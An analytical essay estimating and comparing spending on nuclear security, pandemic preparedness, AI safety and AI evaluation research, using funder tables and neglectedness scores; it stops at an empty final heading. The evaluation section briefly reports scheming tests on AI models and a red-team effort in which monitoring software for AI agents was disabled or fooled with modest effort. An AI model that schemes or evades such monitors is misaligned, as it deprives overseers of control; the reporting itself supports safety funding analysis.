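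The MacArthur Foundation's last nuclear strategy went badly. From 2016, it focused on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs. The timing was bad because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Outside evaluators could not see clearly how the strategy would achieve the foundation's longer-term goals.

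The evaluation and the foundation's exit are weak evidence against the rest of the field. The evaluators warned against treating their findings as a judgement of nuclear security work in general. Some people who know the field attribute the exit to changing priorities inside the foundation. The foundation's earlier grants had supported work that led to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

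Other donors did not fill the gap at first. The Future Fund had planned to give about $10 million a year, but it closed when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, collapsed in 2022. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI and biosecurity. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had hired two specialists for a nuclear programme but had only about $500,000 for them to allocate in 2023. At that time, a gift of $3 million would have increased philanthropic spending on the field by about 10%.

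### Whether weapons budgets count

Government spending on nuclear security is much harder to estimate, because countries pay for it through their defence, energy and foreign ministries. 80,000 Hours guessed that the world spends $10 billion a year or more on preventing nuclear war. It lowered this estimate to $1–10 billion because much of the money protects a single country or gives it an advantage, and some funds non-proliferation work unrelated to the worst scenarios.

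Critics object that 80,000 Hours gave no source for the $10 billion. Some specialists think that the relevant budgets would add up to much less. For example, the arms control bureau of the US State Department had a budget of only $31 million in 2013, though a single bureau is a poor guide to the total. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly making weapons, had a budget of €361 million (about $400 million) in 2016. That scores 4.8, although the agency also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

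People also disagree about whether to count work against the spread of nuclear weapons. This work reduces the number of countries that could start a nuclear war, and guarding uranium and plutonium makes new weapons harder to build, so leaving it out would omit work on a real part of the problem. It does little about the risk of war between the United States and Russia, which already have thousands of warheads. Other items have a much weaker claim to be counted, such as the largest "nuclear" grant in one database of peace and security funding, which paid for storing spent reactor fuel.

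The largest dispute is over whether to count spending on nuclear weapons themselves. The world spent about $82.9 billion on them in 2022, which would score 0.2. Abraham and colleagues leave the roughly $1.2 trillion a year invested in fossil fuels out of climate finance, and the same reasoning would exclude most weapons spending, because the weapons are the source of the danger. Someone who believes that deterrence prevents wars could argue that all weapons spending belongs in the total.

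Some weapons spending should count towards nuclear security, because it pays for safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches and for sensors that help prevent false alarms. If 1% of the $82.9 billion serves these purposes, it adds about $830 million and scores 4.2 on its own, while a 10% share scores 2.2. 80,000 Hours' weighted range of $1–10 billion is roughly 1–12% of weapons spending. A range that wide is reasonable given how little outsiders know about how much of that spending goes to safety.

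A more general objection to weighting is that it requires analysts to judge how much good the existing money does, when they use the spending total because they don't know how much good money does in a field. This objection is strongest against discounting spending for poor results. It is weaker when money clearly goes to a different purpose, such as storing reactor fuel.

### General preparedness and worst-case pandemics

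80,000 Hours estimates that the world, mostly governments, spent about $130 billion in 2024 on preventing disease outbreaks and limiting their harm. It thinks most of this spending would not help in the worst case, a new engineered disease. Some of the money pays for vaccines against known diseases, and some for defences against anthrax, which does not spread from person to person.

Greg Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, weighted existing spending by its relevance to catastrophic pandemics and estimated a total of $1–10 billion a year. 80,000 Hours thinks the most effective kinds of work against worst-case pandemics probably receive less than $100 million, which scores above 6. The broadest and narrowest totals therefore differ by more than six points, or a factor of at least 1,300.

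General pandemic preparedness overlaps with work on worst-case pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, makes grants to poorer countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. A laboratory that usually tests for cholera might also help identify a new virus, but it would do little to protect essential workers from an extremely infectious one. Lewis's range implies that about 1 to 8 cents of each dollar of general spending counts as spending on worst-case pandemics. At 5 cents per dollar, a $50 million laboratory network would add $2.5 million to the weighted total.

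80,000 Hours' list of useful measures against pandemics includes sequencing the genetic material in waste water to spot anything growing exponentially, stockpiling protective equipment, and fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights to sterilise the air. All three would also help against ordinary outbreaks, so an official might record spending on them under public health, air quality or emergency supplies.

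Trackers that sort research grants by disease can show how much goes to influenza, Ebola or coronaviruses, but they can miss work on engineered diseases that nobody has made yet, because those have no names to search for. 80,000 Hours thinks some of the most important recent progress came from work on mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. That work was very different from conventional biosecurity, so a search for familiar pathogens could easily miss it.

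### What the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 change

Cuts to foreign aid put some of the money for general preparedness at risk. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026), from the American environmental group NRDC, reports that total aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest single-year drop on record. The United States accounted for 70% of the drop. A further fall of 6.9%, projected for 2026, would leave aid about 29% below its 2024 level.

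These figures cover aid for every purpose. If all spending on pandemics fell by the same 29%, the total would drop from $130 billion to about $93 billion and the score would rise by 0.3 points. The change would be smaller if governments maintained their domestic spending. Even a very large cut therefore has little effect on a worldwide score, though it can be devastating in a country that relied on aid to run its laboratories.

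If returns are logarithmic, a 29% cut in spending would make the next dollar about 40% more valuable, assuming the remaining work continues as before. But if a laboratory closes and its staff find other jobs, the next donor has to fund the recruitment and training of a new team before it can detect any outbreaks. Money that arrives in time to keep a team together may therefore do much more good than the same amount a year later.

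The cuts affect the climate total even less, because 85% of climate finance in 2024 was spent in the country it came from. International public climate finance fell by 6% that year, and by 24% for the poorest countries, while total climate finance grew by 6%.

### Which orderings hold

Of the three causes, nuclear security receives the least philanthropic money and climate change the most. Pandemic prevention receives about 30 times as much as nuclear security by Founders Pledge's count, and about five times as much by the highest figure in 80,000 Hours' nuclear profile. The nuclear figures are from 2021, but giving to nuclear security would have had to grow several times over since then to change the order.

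The order is the same for all direct spending, with $2 trillion going to climate change, $130 billion to pandemics and perhaps $10 billion to nuclear security. Including all of the 2022 nuclear weapons budgets would raise the nuclear total to about $93 billion, which is still below the pandemic total, but the gap is small enough that errors in either estimate could close it.

Leaving out commercial money narrows the gap between spending on climate change and spending on pandemics. Climate grants came to $134 billion in 2024, almost the same as the $130 billion for pandemics. Climate finance from all public sources, including state-owned banks and companies, was about $760 billion, roughly six times the pandemic total. Abraham and colleagues warn that their data on governments' domestic climate spending are incomplete, so the true ratio could be higher.

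The tenfold ratio in 80,000 Hours' chart compares discounted pandemic spending with undiscounted climate spending, because the pandemic figure is the top of Lewis's weighted range. The discount may be justified, since a solar farm reduces extreme warming more reliably than an anthrax vaccine reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic. But the ratio then depends on a judgement about relevance as well as on the amounts spent. In a note, 80,000 Hours claims more cautiously that catastrophic pandemics are at least five times more neglected than climate change.

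The ranking of pandemics and nuclear security by neglect is the easiest to reverse. Their weighted totals are both $1–10 billion, so these ranges don't show which is more neglected. Comparing the weighted pandemic total with the full nuclear total of $10 billion or more makes pandemics look more neglected, while comparing the full pandemic total with the weighted nuclear total makes nuclear security look at least 13 times more neglected.

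A donor interested only in the best-targeted work against worst-case pandemics would start with the figure of under $100 million. That is at most a tenth of the weighted nuclear total, but it could be about three times nuclear philanthropy. Nuclear grants also vary widely in their relevance to the worst wars, so a fair comparison would require sorting them by the same standard.

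## Spending on AI safety

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Spending on it has grown so fast that a total even two years old is useless for ranking the field today. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the field spent about $9 million in 2017. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put yearly spending on reducing the risk from AI at $10–50 million.

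| Year | Annual spending | What the figure covers | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Whole field (Centre for Effective Altruism) | 8.1 |
| 2019 | $40 million | Donors in effective altruism (80,000 Hours) | 6.8 |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work to reduce the risk from AI (Ord) | 6.6 to 8.0 |
| 2023 | $80 million | Three grantmakers | 6.2 |
| 2025 | $566 million | Funders listed by Manifund | 4.5 |
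| 2026 | $1.85 billion (expected) | Funders listed by Manifund | 3.5 |

The figure for 2023 is the sum of grants from Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund (about $4 million). It excludes spending by companies and governments, as do the figures for 2025 and 2026.

The estimates cover different things, but that can't explain a 200-fold rise. If spending had been flat since 2017, the first estimate would have missed more than 99% of it.

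If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an extra dollar now does about 1/37 as much good as it did when the field had $50 million a year. But the scale of the problem may have changed too. For someone who thinks serious harm from AI is twice as likely as it seemed in 2020, the score for scale rises by 0.6 points.

The growth was also uneven. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, made 100–200 of them a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. It closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since taken over much of this grantmaking and made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, nearly all in 2026. Someone who needed $20,000 for a project in 2025 therefore had much less money to apply for than a reader would expect from the total.

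### Adding up the funders

The last two totals are the sums of two columns in a table that Manifund updated on 1 November 2026. Many of the figures for 2026 are targets or guesses. The last column below is a stricter count of money that funders have already announced, recommended or raised. Where no such figure exists, it uses the funder's total for 2025. The exception is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for which it uses a separate estimate of 2026 giving from Manifund's grant database. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

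| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stricter count for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 527 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 60 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
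| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | 18 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **969** |
| **Neglectedness score** | **4.5** | **3.5** | **4.0** |

Giving more than triples between 2025 and 2026 if every forecast comes true, but rises by 70% on the stricter count. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar in 2026 would be worth 31% as much as in 2025 in the first case and 58% as much in the second. The stricter count is close to the $1 billion figure that 80,000 Hours uses for spending on AI alignment and control.

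Coefficient Giving makes up more than half of the expected total, so its figure affects the total most. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which include pandemics as well as AI. If a quarter of it went to other risks, the expected total would fall to $1.6 billion and the score would rise by about 0.1 points.

The 2025 figure has a similar problem. It combines $324 million from Coefficient Giving's fund for AI with $85 million from a second fund for catastrophic risks of any kind. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. That is more than its public list of grants shows for the whole AI fund, so the list must be missing some.

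The list for 2026 is missing even more. By mid-October it showed $287 million from the two funds. It did not include a $160 million grant to the organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, or $10 million for the institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. A total based on the list alone would leave out almost half of the known money.

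Entries in the list also change after publication. Over two weeks, the 2025 total for the second fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants. A change of that size would barely affect the score for the whole field, but it could change a comparison between two small fields. Analysts should therefore save a dated copy of the data.

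The other large forecasts are less reliable than the figures for past giving. Longview Philanthropy stated its $200 million target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological threats, cybersecurity and effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation's wider goal of $1 billion in a year includes grants it has approved but not yet paid.

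Some of the growth comes from gaps in the 2025 column. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, has no entry for 2025, although it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

### Money that appears twice

Manifund warns that some of the funders in its table give to each other. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and was expected to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

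Even if Coefficient Giving's $1 billion already includes all of Moskovitz's money, these overlaps come to only about $50 million. Removing them would change the score by 0.02 points. Finding every case of regranting would take a lot of work and make almost no difference to the ranking.

A newer arrangement could add the same money to the totals for two cause areas. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit company working on AI safety or biosecurity, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The investment pays for safety work, and the shares may later pay for malaria nets. According to the charity, Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027. An analyst could count the investment under AI safety when the company spends it, and count the gift under malaria only when the charity sells the shares.

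### Databases and donor maps

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace*, a post from August 2026, says the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding. By November it covered $3.5 billion, in more than 4,900 grants going back to 2007. Some of the increase probably comes from older grants that Manifund had only just found. Using the $3.5 billion as an annual total would give a score of 2.9, which would make AI safety look less neglected than even the most generous forecasts for 2026 imply.

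Manifund explains on its method page for Trace that it mostly uses AI to sort grants by cause, and that the AI may make mistakes. When funders do not report their donations, Manifund fills the gaps with its own best guesses. Itemised grants make up only 9% of the $47 million that Trace lists for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Trace lists the fund's 2026 giving as $25 million, while Manifund's table, which relies on private communications, lists it as $40 million.

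Official records also have gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, or 14% of everything the fund has paid out. For a funder known to be active, a rough estimate is better than a zero, but it should be labeled as an estimate so that readers don't mistake the same guess in two databases for independent confirmation.

The AI's sorting is easier to check. The average grant in Trace is about $700,000, so misclassifying the $160 million grant to Resolution would matter as much as misclassifying about 220 average grants. Reading the descriptions of the largest few dozen grants would catch most errors big enough to change the total.

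Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture, adds up the money to study the donors behind groups that campaign for strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured.

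Her map from October 2026 reaches $2.88 billion by combining past grants, transfers and projections. Such a total may help someone estimate how much influence a group of donors has had or could have, but it doesn't measure a year's spending. Suppose a donor transfers $100 million to a fund, which grants $40 million this year and plans to grant the other $60 million later. Adding up the transfer, the grants and the plans gives $200 million, but the field has received $40 million.

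A single large donation can greatly distort an annual total. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million. The grants it lists for 2025 total $7 million. Totals can also include awards that recipients later have to return. The FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million for AI safety in 2022, but some recipients of the fund's grants had to return the money after FTX went bankrupt.

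### Government programmes and donated computing

Manifund's total leaves out government research programmes. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Government institutes that test AI models have larger budgets, which should be counted as spending on evaluation.

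Adding these programmes to the total can count money twice. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both contribute to the Alignment Project and already appear in the table. Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so an analyst can't remove the overlap exactly. An earlier National Science Foundation programme, worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, got $5 million of that from Open Philanthropy.

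Companies also give computing power. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. If the researchers could buy equivalent computing for half the price, the gift would add $25 million a year. Either figure would lower the score by at most 0.03 points.

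### Safety work inside AI companies

The largest uncertainty comes from AI companies, which employ many safety researchers but don't report their cost separately. A rough calculation for 2023 used guesses about the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture, perhaps 25 to 95 people in total, at $300,000 to $600,000 each for salary and overheads. The central estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. That was probably too low even then, because it included little for computing.

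Computing now matters more than salaries in AI safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company should divide its computing among customers, safety research and capability research. In the reference case, 5% goes to safety, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions, not measurements of any company.

Public commitments don't show how much AI companies spend on safety either. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Computing capacity has grown enormously since, so even if OpenAI kept that promise in full, the amount pledged could be a small share of what the company uses today. Gan also cites one leading company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to something other than serving paying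 customers. That could include a lot of safety research, but the accounts don't show how much. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between uses.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments must stretch over years, so they can't go into an annual total. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. It therefore spent something like $12 billion, or about $25 billion a year, on everything from salaries to chips.

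Suppose three companies each spend $25 billion a year in total. The table shows how the score would change if we added the part they spend on safety to the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give.

| Share of company spending that goes to safety | Company total | Total with philanthropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.85 billion | 3.5 |
| 1% | $0.75 billion | $2.6 billion | 3.2 |
| 5% | $3.75 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.5 |
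| 20% | $15 billion | $16.9 billion | 1.5 |

If the share were 5%, company spending would be twice philanthropic spending. This unknown share can change the score by two points, much more than all the errors in the grant records combined.

### Which company work counts

Even if a company published its accounts, it would have to decide which work to call safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 24% were about what happens inside a model, and 11% were about whether models had dangerous abilities.

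Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between research on safety and research on capabilities. Leaving out work on human feedback would cut the count from 80 papers to 49.

People who would count this work point out that it makes models behave better whatever the company's motive. If companies have already found the easy ways to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, a donor's next dollar achieves less. People who would exclude it reply that a method for making today's products more helpful may not help prevent a future system from deceiving its developers. They also worry that better products bring in money for building more powerful models, which could increase the danger.

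The OECD's "principal objective" test for climate aid is a reasonable compromise. By that standard, safety research would count in full if the company would not have paid for it as product development. Most work on human feedback would then count as indirect spending, and the analyst should lower the tractability score to allow for the help it provides. The analyst must still guess what the company would have done, and the company has a reason to give a flattering answer.

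Counting papers is a poor substitute for counting dollars, because a paper can require anything from a few weeks of a researcher's time to thousands of chips. Paper counts also leave out safety work that companies keep secret, for instance to avoid helping people get around their safeguards.

A breakdown of company research by topic may be more useful to a donor than the total. Delaney and colleagues identified three topics on which companies had published little and had weak reasons to do more: building small examples of misaligned models to study, preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, and designing systems to be safe from the start. A donor could reasonably treat these as more neglected than the field as a whole. However, the count is more than two years old, and at least one of the topics has since begun to attract money. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three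 other funders offered up to $10 million for research on interactions between AI systems.

### Money from Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of shares promised to charity. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares of their own, and the company adds up to three more for each one. These two pools were together worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and this third pool was worth $112 billion at the offer price.

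None of this giving belongs in the 2026 spending total. Most Anthropic employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has announced no timetable for its grants. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay anything out in a given year. The giving also appears in accounting records before charities spend the money. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had already recorded a large non-cash expense linked to it.

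The founders' pledge is the least certain. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, the promises are voluntary and revocable, and the recipients are undecided. A month before the IPO, the pledge was worth $79 billion at the latest private share price. Its value rose by $33 billion without any founder pledging more shares.

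Much of the money will also go to other causes. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund might give money directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that some charities that work on global poverty or wild animal welfare are preparing for donations from the company's staff. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

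Someone making a decision that will play out over several years still needs an estimate of what is coming. One way to get it is

expected yearly money = value of the pool × chance that donors give it × share for AI safety × share paid out each year

The table applies this formula with invented percentages, at the share price of 23 November.

| Pool | Value | Chance given | Share for AI safety | Paid out each year | Expected yearly money |
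|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges and company matches | $70 billion | 100% | 10% | 10% | $700 million |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | 70% | 10% | 5% | $410 million |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 100% | 5% | 5% | $190 million |

The pools would then supply about $1.3 billion a year. Adding that to the expected total for 2026 gives $3.15 billion and lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.0. The score would be 2.2 if AI safety received five times that share of each pool, and 3.4 if it received a fifth of that share. The promised fortune of more than $250 billion therefore lowers the score by between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

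Donors may also make money available years before anyone spends it. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario in which gifts from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation make $6.84 billion available for AI safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion well. The first figure scores 2.3 and the second 4.1. The scenario dates from before the flotation and uses a narrow definition of the field, which puts 2025 spending at $0.22 billion, less than half the total in Manifund's table. It is more useful for showing the difference between available and spent money than for its exact amounts.

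For a donor choosing between fields this year, the current total is the right starting point, because the later gifts have not yet paid for anything. But they do affect when to give. If spending rises from $1.85 billion to $3.15 billion and returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent now does about 1.7 times as much good as one spent after the rise, so a donor who favours AI safety has a reason to give before the rise instead of saving. The advantage is smaller if the later gifts would have paid for the same project, since the early dollar then only makes it happen sooner.

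A student who will spend three years training should look at the spending total expected when they finish, and at how many other people are likely to enter the field by then. Simply adding next year's gifts to this year's spending would be misleading, because some funders have already reacted to the expected gifts. Berger told an audience in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth.

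These gifts also depend on the financial success of the industry that the field is trying to make safer. If Anthropic's share price halved, the amount supplied by the three pools in the example would fall from $1.3 billion to about $650 million a year, and the score would rise from 3.0 to 3.2.

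## Spending on AI evaluation research

AI evaluation research measures what AI systems can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards hold, and develops methods for measuring these things. Manifund's table of AI safety funders has no separate column for this work, so an analyst has to build a total from government budgets, tax filings and grant announcements. Most of those records cover organisations that do several kinds of work.

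### What the field contains

Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks and whether they can carry out AI research on their own. These tests are hard to classify because companies can sell many of the same abilities. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the nonprofits METR and Epoch AI, asks AI agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses it as evidence of what AI agents could do if they acted against their developers' wishes, but a company that sells a coding assistant would be just as interested in the score.

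Behavioural tests check whether a system deceives people or goes beyond its instructions. Building on early work of this kind, Apollo Research now tests models for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. This work overlaps with alignment research, since someone who measures scheming before and after a new kind of training is both testing a model and trying to fix it.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. An analyst could reasonably classify that project as evaluation, AI control or computer security.

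Benchmark builders write sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the organization also evaluated Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. Results on the same problems therefore show the public how AI is progressing and help companies judge their products. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help advance AI, and says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

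Researchers in the science of measurement study the tests themselves. For example, METR has examined how its modelling assumptions affect its estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It published this work as a short research note while also working on many other projects, so a grant record would not show what the work cost.

The last category is testing before a model's release, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official rules for research statistics don't count running an existing test as research. But IFP, an American think tank, explains that finding a model's highest performance requires experimenting with the software around it. Evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Some of this routine testing produces new knowledge about measurement,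 although it would appear in a budget as a service.

### Government budgets

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. This is about $89 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money pays for tests of leading models, research on alignment and control, policy advice and operations, but AISI does not publish a breakdown.

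AISI also makes grants and says it can mobilise more than £15 million for them. In one programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, the UK government offered researchers up to £200,000 per project. An analyst who counts AISI's full budget and then adds the same grants from a university's accounts will count that money twice.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute in October, without specifying the number of years. Spread over three years, this would add $54 million a year. Adding the whole sum to the 2026 total would be a mistake, because more than half of the British financial year had passed by the time of the announcement.

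The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its budget for 2026 has three published values:

- $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to the members of Congress who oversee spending bills.
- $11 million in the slides that Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, presented for NIST.
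- About $15 million by IFP's count, which adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

IFP's figure is the best for a spending total, because the loan pays for work now even if CAISI has to repay it later. The choice of figure makes little difference to the scores anyway. Going from $10 million to $15 million lowers CAISI's own neglectedness score by 0.35 points and hardly affects the score for the whole field.

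The administration asked Congress for $28 million for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal, while IFP puts the request at $27 million. A request is a poor substitute for an appropriation because Congress can change it. Congress had not settled the budget when NIST presented its slides in June, and the House version gave NIST's laboratories slightly less in total than the administration had requested and about 14% less than in 2026.

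Even CAISI's small budget covers more than tests. NIST (2026) lists CAISI's focus areas as supporting the adoption of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and helping to deploy and protect American systems securely. Someone worried about catastrophic accidents would not want to count spending on all of these.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks, and the breakdown of that estimate offers a rough way to divide CAISI's budget. IFP assigns $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, $10.2 million to sharing findings and coordinating with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remainder pays for leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. Excluding these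 shared costs, 47% goes to developing evaluations and standards and 26% to monitoring and testing. The estimate is for a larger organisation, so CAISI may divide its current budget differently.

Congress gave NIST another $45 million for AI research and measurement science outside CAISI. Much of this might belong in a total for AI measurement in general, but little of it in a total limited to severe risks. AI Forge also covers more than evaluation. Manifund lists AI Forge's subjects as interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, but does not give the number of awards. Ten awards would cost about $15 million.

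### Independent evaluators and private funds

METR tests AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The most recent tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* covers 2024 and lists revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. The $8.2 million is the right figure for that year's spending, because METR kept the other $5.4 million for later.

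Counting award announcements instead would also mislead, because one award can fund work at more than one organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, among that year's winners of a large philanthropic award. METR also receives money from AISI, Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, so adding its spending to theirs would count the same money twice.

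Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, within limits, but METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity therefore can't fund METR directly. The Astralis Foundation, one of METR's supporters, also refuses money from employees of major AI companies. If other independent evaluators adopt the same rule, evaluation could stay short of money while funding for AI safety as a whole grows.

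Investment in Apollo Research complicates the count. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that investors had funded a new team to build monitoring products. The announcement names the investors but gives no amount. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* estimates that the round raised about $20 million.

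Even an exact figure for the round would not show a year's spending on evaluation, because Apollo can spend the money over several years and raised it for products rather than research. Macroscopic Ventures also invested in the round, so an analyst who takes Macroscopic's total giving from another table has to check whether it includes this investment. Apollo's purchase of intellectual property from its old nonprofit moved money from one part of the organisation to another without paying for any new tests, so counting it would overstate spending on evaluation.

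Epoch AI publishes the amount and date of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. Its dated grants for 2025 total about $10 million, including $8.5 million in general support from Coefficient Giving. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million in general support, 18 months after the previous general grant. If the new grant has to last 18 months, it provides about $15 million a year; if it has to last three years, it provides $7.6 million a year. Counting the whole grant in 2026 would make it look as if Epoch AI's spending had more than doubled from 2025 to 2026.

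Few of these grants name a benchmark. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Someone searching grant titles for "benchmark" would find only $270,000 of the year's $10 million, which understates spending on evaluation. Counting the whole $10 million would overstate it, because Epoch AI also studies data centres, computing and economic trends.

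Evaluation spending is even harder to estimate for FAR.AI, another research nonprofit. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made during 2025 but, again, does not give their duration. The money funds red-teaming and research on deception, and also a governance team, fellowships, workshops and other events. If the commitments cover two years, FAR.AI can spend about $15 million a year, perhaps a quarter of it on evaluation.

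One of FAR.AI's supporters is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up in 2023 with more than $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund made most of its grants in 2024 and 2025, has named no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Using the fund's average annual giving to estimate its 2026 spending could therefore overstate the field's total for that year.

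Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI companies, committed $5 million in September 2026 to safety research, including work on red-teaming methods and on the tendency of models to detect when they are being tested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting AI companies to inspect each other under independent supervision. The total should not include this prize until someone wins it.

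### The cost of computing

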